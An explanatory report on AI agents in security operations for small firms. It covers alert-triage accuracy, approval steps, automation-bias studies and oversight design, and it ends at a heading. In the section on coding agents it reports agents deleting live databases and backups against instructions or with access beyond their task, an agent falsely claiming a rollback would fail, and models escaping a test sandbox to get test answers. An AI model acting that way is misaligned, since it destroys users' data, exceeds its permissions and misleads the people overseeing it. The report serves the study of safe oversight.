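Suppose the firm's bookkeeper signs in from a hotel in Spain on payroll morning and creates an email rule that moves the bank's messages into a folder. Both actions are innocent, but criminals who take over an email account also sign in from unexpected places and create such rules to hide messages from the owner.

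According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. If the agent's confidence is below a threshold, it sends the case and its reasoning to a Blackpoint analyst. Otherwise, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends the open sessions and logs its reasoning. This takes under two minutes on average and as little as 21 seconds, so the bookkeeper could lose access to email by 7:42.

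Nobody at the firm or its MSP approves the lockout. Linask confirms in *The Next SOC Shift Is Here* that the agent acts without waiting for a person. Blackpoint's analysts set the threshold and list the permitted actions, and they are available by phone "when an MSP has questions", according to Blackpoint Cyber's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*. The bookkeeper would therefore probably ring the office manager, who would ring the MSP, who would ring Blackpoint. They could easily make these calls before the three o'clock payroll deadline, but perhaps not if the lockout happened at 2:45.

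This agent has much less freedom than the one in the accounting example. It can choose how to investigate, but it can take only a short list of actions, which an administrator can reverse. Blackpoint was still validating a version for endpoints.

Blackpoint's chief executive, Gagan Singh, told the trade magazine CRN that for months the agent only made recommendations, and analysts checked whether they would have done the same (Fairfield, 2026, *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*). This was a sensible trial, and Blackpoint had people to read the results, unlike many firms that leave a tool in monitor-only mode. However, its launch material reports a 98% cut in containment time but not how often accounts were wrongly suspended. Agreement with analysts is also a limited measure of accuracy, because an agent trained on their decisions may repeat their mistakes.

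Other vendors handle approval differently. MSSP Alert reports that AgileBlue's agents can respond to a confirmed threat without an analyst's approval. In Digitalisation World's *Guardz Q&A*, Guardz describes a more cautious plan, in which the agent recommends actions to the MSP's administrators and, in some cases, carries them out with the administrators' approval. WatchGuard lets users approve its agent's "write actions", meaning changes to a system, in a chat panel.

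Microsoft offers a triage agent that closes alerts without approval but leaves the response to people. A security administrator has to set it up first. The agent then examines each supported alert, such as an email that an employee has reported as phishing, and closes those it judges to be false alarms. If it judges a threat real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.

This arrangement looks safer because the agent can't lock anyone out, but if the agent closes a real attack as a false alarm, nobody may look at that alert again. It also depends on the customer having an analyst. In a firm without one, the incidents the agent correctly leaves open could go unread, as the antivirus alerts at Ireland's HSE did.

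Microsoft's customers can also use ordinary language to teach the agent how to judge reported emails. An office manager might write that invoices from the accounting company are always genuine. If criminals later took over that company's mailbox, the lesson would make the agent more likely to accept their fake invoices. Microsoft advises against such universal statements and shows users a preview of each lesson, but a non-specialist may not see the danger in a statement that has been true for years.

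### How often agents close real attacks

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a triage agent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. An agent that closed every alert there would be right about 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack. The share of attack alerts that an agent closes is a more useful measure.

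Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured that share in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under a staged attack, which produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. They built five agents on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search the logs for evidence before closing the alert or passing it to a person.

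The best of the five agents closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst closed 70.2%. About one in 12 of the alerts the best agent closed came from the attack. More computation did not help. The worst agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, and processed more than six times as much text per alert as the best one, which made a few searches and then decided.

Many of the wrong closures followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chose each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or address. An office manager who takes a console with no alerts as proof of safety makes a similar mistake. But most alerts are harmless, so closing them after an empty search is usually right.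 Across the five designs, it was right 937 times and wrong 211 times.

The 40.4% figure probably overstates the danger in some ways. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from the attacker's early scanning of web servers and only two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. One scan can set off dozens of alerts, and a person who receives any of them may discover the attack, so an agent that closes 40% of attack alerts doesn't necessarily miss 40% of attacks. GPT-4.1 was also about 18 months old when the study appeared, and newer models may do better.

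Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that divides the work among four agents. The first plans the investigation and proposes a decision, and the second runs the searches. The third, which can't see the first agent's private reasoning, challenges the proposal. The fourth, a judge, decides or asks for more evidence, and it may not close an alert just because a search found nothing. With the same model and alerts, this system closed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It passed about 230 alerts to people, and about 12 of those were harmless.

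A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in this arrangement, so how an agent gathers and checks evidence may matter more than the size of its model. But the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same set of alerts, so it could do worse on another company's network. Even 3.1% is above the 2% limit that Ndichu and colleagues give as typical for alert filters in production.

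Some of the better results come from much weaker tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect scores for an agent on six invented alerts. Simple rules had caught 75% of the attacks, which in a set of six must mean three out of four, so the agent caught only one more. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four in one trial in 16. *CORTEX* (2025) used a wider range of scenarios and found that several cooperating agents raised substantially fewer false alarms than a single agent.

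The agents in both the six-alert test and the one by Tsegai and colleagues could read records but not change anything. The tests therefore measured how often an agent overlooks an attack, but not how often it takes a harmful action, such as breaking a working system.

Repairs could well be harder than sorting alerts because they take several steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step repair without a mistake only about 60% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about incident-response agents, told TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. For example, an agent that wrongly blames a server for an outage might restart it and, when the problem persists, change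 the server's settings.

### Approval or speed

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications and concluded that the evidence "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making" in critical security operations. They argue that analysts supply knowledge of the organisation, recognise threats unlike those in a model's training data and can answer for their decisions. They also found that only a small share of the systems had been tested in working security centres.

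Most of the field evidence found on language models concerns assistants. In one organisation, 45 analysts put 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months, mainly to understand commands and to write or edit text. In a Microsoft trial with 149 novices, those with an AI assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate than those without one. This result is encouraging for people without much training, but Microsoft was evaluating its own product and the trial was not blinded. In both cases, a person still made the decision.

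The survey found that evidence is missing, not that autonomous agents do harm. It appeared in May 2026, before Blackpoint released its agent, and vendors may have better data than they publish.

In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), Curt Aubley, chief executive of the security company Sevii, argues instead that defenders can match the speed of attackers only if AI acts "without waiting for human approval at every step". As with the earlier tools, this argument is strongest for a firm with nobody on duty overnight. Aubley sells such a system and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but vendors who keep an approval step also have products to sell.

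The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Aubley would still require approval before an agent isolates, restarts or patches a high-value system, and would let it act alone only on low-risk ones. This does not settle which systems count as high-value, and a small firm may never have listed its own.

The answer also depends on the action and the day. Suppose an agent detects a suspicious sign-in at 2 a.m., and a false lockout would cost the firm £300 in lost work. If the attack is real, waiting until morning gives the attacker a 25% chance of stealing £20,000, an expected loss of £5,000. The agent should then lock the account whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 6%. If the account belongs to the firm's only administrator and it is payroll day, a false lockout might cost £5,000, and the agent should lock the account only if the chance of a real attack is above 50%.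 To calculate this, the agent needs to have been told about the payroll.

### Two databases deleted by coding agents

The closest evidence on harmful actions comes from coding agents, which write and run software for developers. Both agents described below had the kind of access to live systems that a repair agent would need, though neither was a defensive tool.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent could run commands on the application's live database, and it deleted the data during a freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Lemkin wrote on X that the database had held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked for a reason, the agent answered that it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered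 the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would keep development databases separate from live ones.

The agent's statement about the rollback was the more dangerous of its two errors because a less experienced user might have believed it and started over, as some Windows users reportedly did after the false trojan alarm in May 2026.

The word "panicked" explains very little, because a language model writes such an answer afterwards as a plausible reply to the question, and the answer may have nothing to do with what caused the deletion. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research which found that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what determines its answer. This matters for security agents too, because Blackpoint and Microsoft both offer the agent's written reasoning as a way to check its decisions. A log of the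 searches and commands the agent ran is better evidence than its written reasoning.

The startup PocketOS lost its database in April 2026. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, found an access key in the company's code while doing a routine task. The agent used the key to reach the live database and deleted it, along with the backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

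At that speed, a person can prevent the damage only if the command needs their approval before it runs. Larger deletions can be almost as fast. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in another case an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

The two losses differed most in their backups. Replit's rollback still worked after the agent deleted the live data, whereas the PocketOS agent could delete the backups as well. A small firm that lets an agent make repairs therefore needs at least one backup that the agent's account can't delete.

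The PocketOS agent also used access that was not part of its task, through a key in the code. Anyone who checked only its assigned permissions would have missed that key. Models have also used access they were not given during tests. According to TechTarget, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to get the answers to a test.

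These cases are weak evidence about a product like Blackpoint's, whose agent chooses from a few account actions that an administrator can undo. They are more relevant to agents that can run any command on a server.

### A second model in place of the expert

A firm without a security expert might use a second AI model to check the first, or an ordinary tool's verdict. This works only if the checking model doesn't simply accept what it reads. Liu and Gao published a study of this problem in October 2026.

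Researchers gave language models short pieces of C and C++ code and asked whether each contained a security flaw. Every flawed piece had a matching version in which programmers had fixed the flaw. The study covered 916 such pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits. The models also received notes in the style of a scanning tool, some of them false. A false assurance stated that the code contained a safety check when it did not, and a false alarm stated that a check was missing when it was there. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed in 2024 because it lacked this kind of check, in that case on the length of a list.

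False assurances that a check was present did much more harm than false alarms that one was missing. They lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. A model told that a check is missing tends to look for it and find it, but has less reason to look when told the check is present. True notes from the tool added only about two points to accuracy.

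Liu and Gao's study tested code audits, not security alerts, but an agent that trusted a tool's reports in the same way could repeat the mistake of Hospital C's provider in Ireland, which wrongly assumed that the antivirus had dealt with the attacker's tools. The AI answers on Microsoft's forum in May 2026 treated a false alarm as real. However, they were replies to users' posts, and the AI presumably could not examine the computer, whereas Liu and Gao's models were given the code.

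Telling a model to be more sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points in the first set of examples but failed in a second set. It worked better to have the model check each of the tool's claims in a separate request and then show it which claims had failed. In cases with false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 points for one model and by half as much for another, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

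Tsegai and colleagues also found that a review helps only if the reviewer starts fresh. In two of their five designs, the model reconsidered its decision in the same conversation, which did far more harm than good. The judge in their later system worked separately.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, criticising its own decision | 16 | 79 |
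| The same model, answering its own checking questions | 25 | 132 |
| A separate judge, after a separate challenge | 31 | 0 |

A separate reviewer may still miss the same things as the first model. All five original designs missed the same attack alert in 26 of the 225 cases, compared with about nine if their mistakes had been independent. They used the same model and searched the same logs, so a firm that runs one model five times gets much less than five independent checks. A model from another vendor might help, but it would still depend on the same logs. Attackers may also plant text in an email or a file to mislead an agent, and the same text could mislead the model that checks its work.

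A second model can therefore do part of an expert's job, mainly checking whether the evidence supports a technical conclusion. It can't supply facts that are missing from the records. The sign-in from Spain looks the same in the log whether the bookkeeper is on holiday or a criminal has the password. A security expert couldn't tell from the log either, but the office manager could find out by phoning the bookkeeper.

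## Experiments on how people use automated advice

Asking a person to approve a security tool's actions makes the tool safer only if that person overrules it mostly when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this in aviation, medicine and, more recently, security. Less expert people seem to follow wrong advice more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks, and professionals add less safety than one might hope. No published experiment seems to have tested the owners and office managers who run these tools in small firms.

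### From a flight simulator to a security assistant

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The others watched the instruments themselves and did better at monitoring. Students with the computer missed events that it failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations when other, correct instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

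*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether knowing about AI protects people from such errors. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more experience, then levelled off among those with the most. If this holds for security tools, an office manager who has read about AI and tried a chatbot might be more at risk than one who distrusts computers. But only 25 participants answered both of the survey's AI quiz questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about people who understand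 AI well.

Microsoft has run several trials of Security Copilot, an assistant that uses a language model to answer questions about alerts and settings. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), 149 people without security expertise and 147 security professionals investigated a simulated ransomware attack and an email fraud. Half of each group had the assistant. It raised the novices' average score from 7.15 to 9.67 out of 15, a gain of 35%, and the professionals' from 9.07 to 9.74, a gain of 7%. (Ndichu and colleagues mistakenly give the professionals' 7% as the novices' gain.) Novices with the assistant did about as well as professionals, but the professionals had none of their usual tools, and Microsoft acknowledges that the tasks closely matched what the assistant could do.

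Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, came closer to the conditions in a small firm by hiring 181 freelancers to solve sign-in and device problems in a simulated small organisation. Forty-nine of them had no more than a year's experience managing either devices or user accounts. Freelancers with Security Copilot scored 6.97 out of 11, compared with 5.18 for those without it, and worked 30% faster at equal accuracy. The less experienced freelancers seemed to gain more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

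In a later trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) asked 162 administrators to improve a small organisation's sign-in rules. Access to an AI agent's suggestions raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.66 out of 4. On the hardest task, finding missing protections, the score tripled but reached only 0.46 out of 1.

Microsoft staff ran these trials on Microsoft products, and the company paid the participants. The trials also did not test what people do when the advice is wrong, which is a bigger limitation for judging safety. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure overreliance. In the novice trial, an automated grader counted how many of 15 key facts each written summary contained, and found 10.6 with the assistant and 5.9 without. The researchers did not set it to check for unsupported claims,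 so a summary with ten correct facts and three invented ones would have scored the same as one with only the ten correct facts.

The novices also misjudged how much the assistant had helped. They estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes, but people without it finished only about five minutes later, partly because many gave up. An operator's impression that a tool saves time is therefore weak evidence that it does.

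### Do less expert people rely on automation more?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also under 26 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed to answer, wrong AI advice led the cadets to switch to the wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the survey group. The paper's main figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

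The cadets' training in using AI may explain this gap, but they also differed from the public in other ways. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, neither of which predicted who followed wrong advice. The public also took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

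Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% is a poor measure of distrust because it probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted their first answer in only about half of those rounds.

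Studies of doctors are a better test of expertise because doctors do the task for a living. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. On average, the AI made them more accurate. But in 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7%), a specialist who had been on the correct side of an important clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Only 29 judgements moved from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI. Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, since nobody repeated the task without the AI.

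Half of the judgements had a ten-second countdown. The specialists followed the AI across the threshold 19 times in each half, but their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried.

More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher experience bracket, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15. Only two of the 28 specialists had less than five years' experience, so the result mostly compares experienced people with very experienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed.

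People can also lose expertise once they have help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided within three months of getting AI support. Technicians at an MSP might similarly lose some of their skill if an agent investigates most of their alerts.

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. (Their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.) Five of the studies that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. The bias was much weaker in the other three,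 which used experts on tasks close to their own jobs. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on such tasks.

Expertise and motivation are hard to separate in this comparison. A doctor reading a scan knows more than an online worker judging a stranger's risk of reoffending, but also cares more about getting it right. The same review found that harder tasks increased reliance, and in many of the studies that found bias, people had to predict uncertain future events. On balance, experience with the task probably reduces reliance on wrong advice, but the evidence that general knowledge of AI does so is less consistent.

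### How much safety an analyst's approval adds

The most useful experiment for security tools is Microsoft's trial of its triage agent on emails reported as phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional analysts 25 real emails each. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation. Another 52 worked without the agent, and the rest received the emails in an order set by the agent, without knowing that it had done so.

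The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. Each analyst's set included a harmless email that the agent appeared to label malicious and a phishing email that it appeared to label not malicious. Bono told the group that saw the verdicts to expect "malicious" to be right 80% of the time and "not malicious" to be right 95% of the time.

| The email | The agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the agent | Wrong answers without it |
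|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing | Not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

Wrong automated advice did the most harm when it cleared a phishing email. The share of analysts who missed the email rose from 17% to 46%, while a wrong "malicious" verdict made no statistically significant difference. The language models that checked code in Liu and Gao's study had the same weakness.

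Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without question. That may be true, but each analyst saw only one false alarm, and the groups were too small to rule out that the agent raised the error rate on false alarms by as much as 25 percentage points.

The figures also allow an estimate of what an approval step would add. Suppose the agent calls 100 emails malicious and is right about 80. Analysts who have to approve each verdict would release about nine of the 20 harmless emails (in the earlier formula, *r* is 0.46), but also about ten of the 80 phishing emails (*w* is 0.12). The firm would let through roughly one real attack for every false alarm it avoided. This would do more harm than good for email, where a false alarm may only delay a message, but it could be worthwhile if each false alarm shut down a server.

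If the analysts behaved the same way with a more accurate agent, they would release more phishing emails for each false alarm they caught. If the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 99% of the time, they would release about 26 phishing emails for each false alarm caught. If the verdicts were right only half the time, they would catch almost four false alarms for each phishing email released.

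Bono argues that having analysts review the emails that the agent clears would bring little benefit, because the analysts mostly agree with the agent. The trial's numbers make this debatable. If 100 cleared emails included five phishing ones, analysts would catch two or three of them and wrongly flag about 13 harmless ones. Reviewing all 100 would take 84 minutes at the average of 50 seconds per email, or about half an hour for each attack caught. A firm that had just lost money to email fraud might consider that worthwhile.

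Analysts with less than a year in the job found more of the phishing emails than their seniors, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported emails. If so, recent practice at the task matters more than seniority, and an office manager who sees a handful of alarms a year would be at a disadvantage.

People also make many mistakes without advice. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants sorting simulated company emails mistook 25% of the phishing messages for legitimate ones and 11% of the legitimate messages for phishing. An approver with those error rates would reject many correct removals.

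*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that over-reliance on language models was a central concern in interviews with 25 people in security operations, from analysts to managers. However, the analysts in Bono's trial missed nearly half of the wrongly cleared emails even after a warning that some verdicts would be wrong.

### When people stop listening

People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a tool that is right. Liu and Gao call this disuse and note that false alarms often cause it. In security teams, it occurs alongside alert fatigue, in which a stream of alerts wears analysts out and they pay less attention to each one.

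*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The paper puts the share of false positives at up to 99% in one place and up to 80% in another, so these figures are best read as reports from badly affected teams. Ignoring an alert doesn't prove that the analyst distrusts the tool, because a team with time for only 1,500 alerts a day has to ignore the other 3,000 or so, however accurate they are.

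A small firm with eight alarms a year won't have this volume problem, but it could still lose trust in the tool after a few false alarms. Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool is good, meaning that nine in ten of its alarms are right, and a 20% chance that it is poor, with only half of them right. After one false alarm, the chance that the tool is good falls to 44%, and after three independent false alarms it falls to 3%.

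Mistakes count separately only if they are independent. Forty copies of a false alarm from one faulty rule count as one mistake, which leaves the chance that the tool is good at about 44%. An operator who counted them as 40 mistakes would be certain that the tool was poor and might switch it off. That would be an overreaction even if the tool were poor, because an alarm with a 50% chance of being real is well worth checking.

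Some people who disabled their antivirus software during the Webroot incident had a better reason, since it was still removing files they needed. This was not disuse if they switched it back on once the vendor had fixed the fault.

People are often right to rely on a tool. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, summarises a 2021 experiment in which 865 people used tools of varying accuracy to judge whether websites were genuine. People whose trust matched the tool's performance relied on it more, and greater reliance helped them avoid phishing sites. A remedy that only made people more suspicious of their tools could therefore do harm.

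### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

An explanation can make people trust a wrong verdict more instead of helping them spot the error. According to Liu and Gao, earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Kahn and colleagues write that oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

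The analysts in Bono's phishing trial saw an explanation with every verdict. For the phishing emails that the agent appeared to clear, Bono attached a generic justification for a harmless email, chosen to fit the content. Nearly half of the analysts accepted the verdict, which shows that a plausible explanation is not enough to reveal a mistake. No group saw verdicts without explanations, so the trial can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt the analysts' judgment. An explanation that an office manager could check, such as "this file arrived with last night's update from your accounting company", might work better than a list of suspicious technical features.

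Telling people about a tool's reliability has had mixed results. In the aircraft experiment, cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The public responded almost equally to both descriptions. A reliability label may therefore help people who have learned to use such information but do little for those who haven't.

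The analysts in Bono's study knew that 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, and still missed 46% of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared. Some of these misses were reasonable. Analysts earned four points for identifying a phishing email and one for a harmless email, so answering "malicious" scored better on average whenever the chance of phishing exceeded 20%. If they started from 5%, they needed evidence about five times as likely to appear in a phishing email as in a harmless one. A reader who takes an accurate confidence score seriously will usually accept the verdict, even in the rare cases when it is wrong.

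Confidence scores may also work better in theory than in practice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes matching the confidence shown to analysts to the consequences of a wrong decision. The evidence comes from simulations. The researchers have planned a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners but have not yet run it.

Having people decide before they see the advice has better support. Liu and Gao cite research in which it reduced over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche found studies in which people who formed their own view first used AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, however. People in the aircraft experiment gave their own answer first, and members of the public still switched to the wrong answer in 18% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The pathologists had judged every image alone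 two weeks earlier, yet in their final estimates they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much deciding first reduces reliance.

This remedy is also hard to apply to a tool that acts automatically. By the time the office manager hears about the accounting program, the tool has already classified the file and quarantined it. An MSP technician who reviews proposed actions could look at the evidence before seeing the tool's classification, but would have to do so for every alert, including the many that turn out to be routine.

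Making it easier to disagree with a tool may be more practical. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Restoring a file from quarantine can take much more effort than correcting a label, as Webroot's customers found. A simple restore button might therefore lead to more corrections, though the experiment does not show how many people would also press it when the tool was right.

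### An office manager with a quarantine notice

These experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of the effects in small firms than to their magnitude. The students, doctors and analysts could usually check the advice against something in front of them, such as a set of instruments, a tissue image or an email. An office manager who sees only a threat name and the word "high" has no such evidence to check, so frequent agreement with the tool would not by itself prove bias.

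The office manager has some knowledge that the participants lacked. They know that the accounting program updates itself at the end of the month, that the bookkeeper uses it every day and that nobody has reported anything odd. In Ziadeh and Knoche's terms, this is domain expertise, although it concerns the firm and not malware. It might help with a false alarm on a familiar program. It would help much less if an attacker had tampered with a genuine update, because the program would still be one the firm knows and needs.

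The office manager's incentives also differ from those in the experiments. Microsoft paid its analysts more for finding an attack than for clearing a harmless email. The office manager has to run the payroll by three o'clock, and pressing "Restore" seems to solve that problem at once. Most of these experiments measured whether people follow a tool too readily, but a person under this kind of pressure may be more likely to overrule it when it is right. The pathologists relied more on the AI when they were short of time, but they had no reason to want it to be wrong.

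Mistakes were also far more common in the experiments than in good antivirus software. Bono's analysts saw two wrong verdicts in 25 emails, and the aircraft advice was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An office manager whose tool has been right for three years may therefore be less alert to a mistake than the experiments suggest.

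The results probably apply best to non-specialists when a tool misses an attack. Security analysts were nearly three times as likely to miss a phishing email when the agent had cleared it, even though they had the email open and knew the agent was sometimes wrong. An office manager whose console shows no alerts gets the same kind of reassurance, but has no email to examine and no warning that there might be something to find.

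## Oversight that a non-specialist can carry out

A small organisation has no security analysts, so the oversight it does itself has to rest on what its staff already know. An office manager, for example, can't tell whether a file is malicious but knows that payroll is due at three o'clock. Published schemes for supervising security tools, however, mostly call for judgements about files and attacks. Mohsin and colleagues, for instance, describe five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full automation, and match them to the roles of analysts in a security operations centre.

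### Dividing the work

The earlier comparison of acting and asking depended on how likely an alarm is to be right and how bad each mistake would be, and different people know these two things.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this file malicious? | The vendor or a security analyst |
| Has an attacker reached other computers? | A security analyst |
| Which systems must work today? | The operator |
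| Is the bookkeeper really in Spain? | The operator, by phoning |
| Can the staff work on paper until tomorrow? | The operator |

The operator can answer most of the questions about harm in advance, and the vendor or MSP can turn the answers into settings. *C_F* is again the harm from a false action, *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, and *L* is the expected harm if a real attack continues until somebody decides. Acting at once causes an average harm of (1−*p*)·*C_F*. Waiting causes an average harm of *p*·*L*, assuming the person who eventually decides gets it right. The tool should therefore act alone whenever *p* is above *C_F* ÷ (*C_F* + *L*).

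An operator can estimate what each kind of mistake would cost without examining any files, and the tool's threshold for acting follows from those estimates. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200 and leaving a real attack on it costs £5,000, the tool should isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an attack is above 4%. If wrongly isolating a server costs £6,000 during working hours and leaving it under attack costs £20,000, the threshold is 23%. At night, when wrongly isolating the server might cost £300, the threshold falls to 1.5%.

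These figures would be guesses, and a tool's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. But a rough guess is enough to decide which computers the tool should act on and which it should ask about.

### Asking only before serious actions

One workable rule is to let the tool act alone unless the action is hard to undo or affects a system the operator has named. The operator then gets a few questions a year, each important enough for a phone call. Microsoft's larger customers could do something similar by giving servers a stricter automation level than laptops.

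The list of named systems will go out of date. If a clinic moves its appointment book to a new computer and nobody tells the provider, the tool will treat that computer as an ordinary PC. Attackers also target the systems a business can't do without, so the tool would be waiting for an answer where delay does the most harm.

A partial action can reduce that harm. The tool could disconnect a server from the internet at once and ask before disconnecting it from the office network. The receptionist could still open records, while a remote attacker would normally lose control of the server. This would not stop ransomware that was already running. Similarly, the tool could quarantine a file and ask before deleting it.

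An action that is correct when taken can become wrong later. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, lists internet addresses that attackers have used but advises organisations to investigate them before blocking, because an address may later pass to a harmless service. An office manager can't do that investigation. If blocks expired after a week unless an analyst renewed them, a new supplier using a previously blocked address would at least not be cut off permanently.

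### A cap on machines per hour

A cap limits how many computers a tool may disrupt within an hour without a person's approval, so that a faulty rule like Webroot's does less damage. In a clinic with 30 computers and a cap of three, a bad rule would remove the appointment program from three computers, and the staff could share the other 27. The cap has to suit the size of the organisation, unlike Microsoft's fixed threshold of ten further devices.

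A cap also holds the tool back when a real attack hits many computers at once. Suppose a faulty rule costs the clinic £15,000 without a cap and £1,000 with one, while the cap adds £100,000 of damage in a real attack large enough to reach it. The cap then saves money on average only if faulty rules are more than seven times as common as such attacks. If the yearly chance of such an attack is 1%, a faulty rule would have to occur in more than 7% of years, which seems high for a good product. If an analyst always answered within ten minutes and that kept the added damage to £20,000, the required ratio would fall to about 1.4.

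The cap also works better if it depends on the evidence. A program that has run unchanged for six months is more likely to have triggered a new rule than to have become malicious, so the tool can pause before acting. It should not pause when something is rapidly encrypting files. This distinction would not have helped the firm whose accounting program updated itself overnight, because the file was new. A cap would also not have prevented the crashes caused by CrowdStrike's 2024 update, because the tool took no action against those computers.

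### Screens that state the consequences

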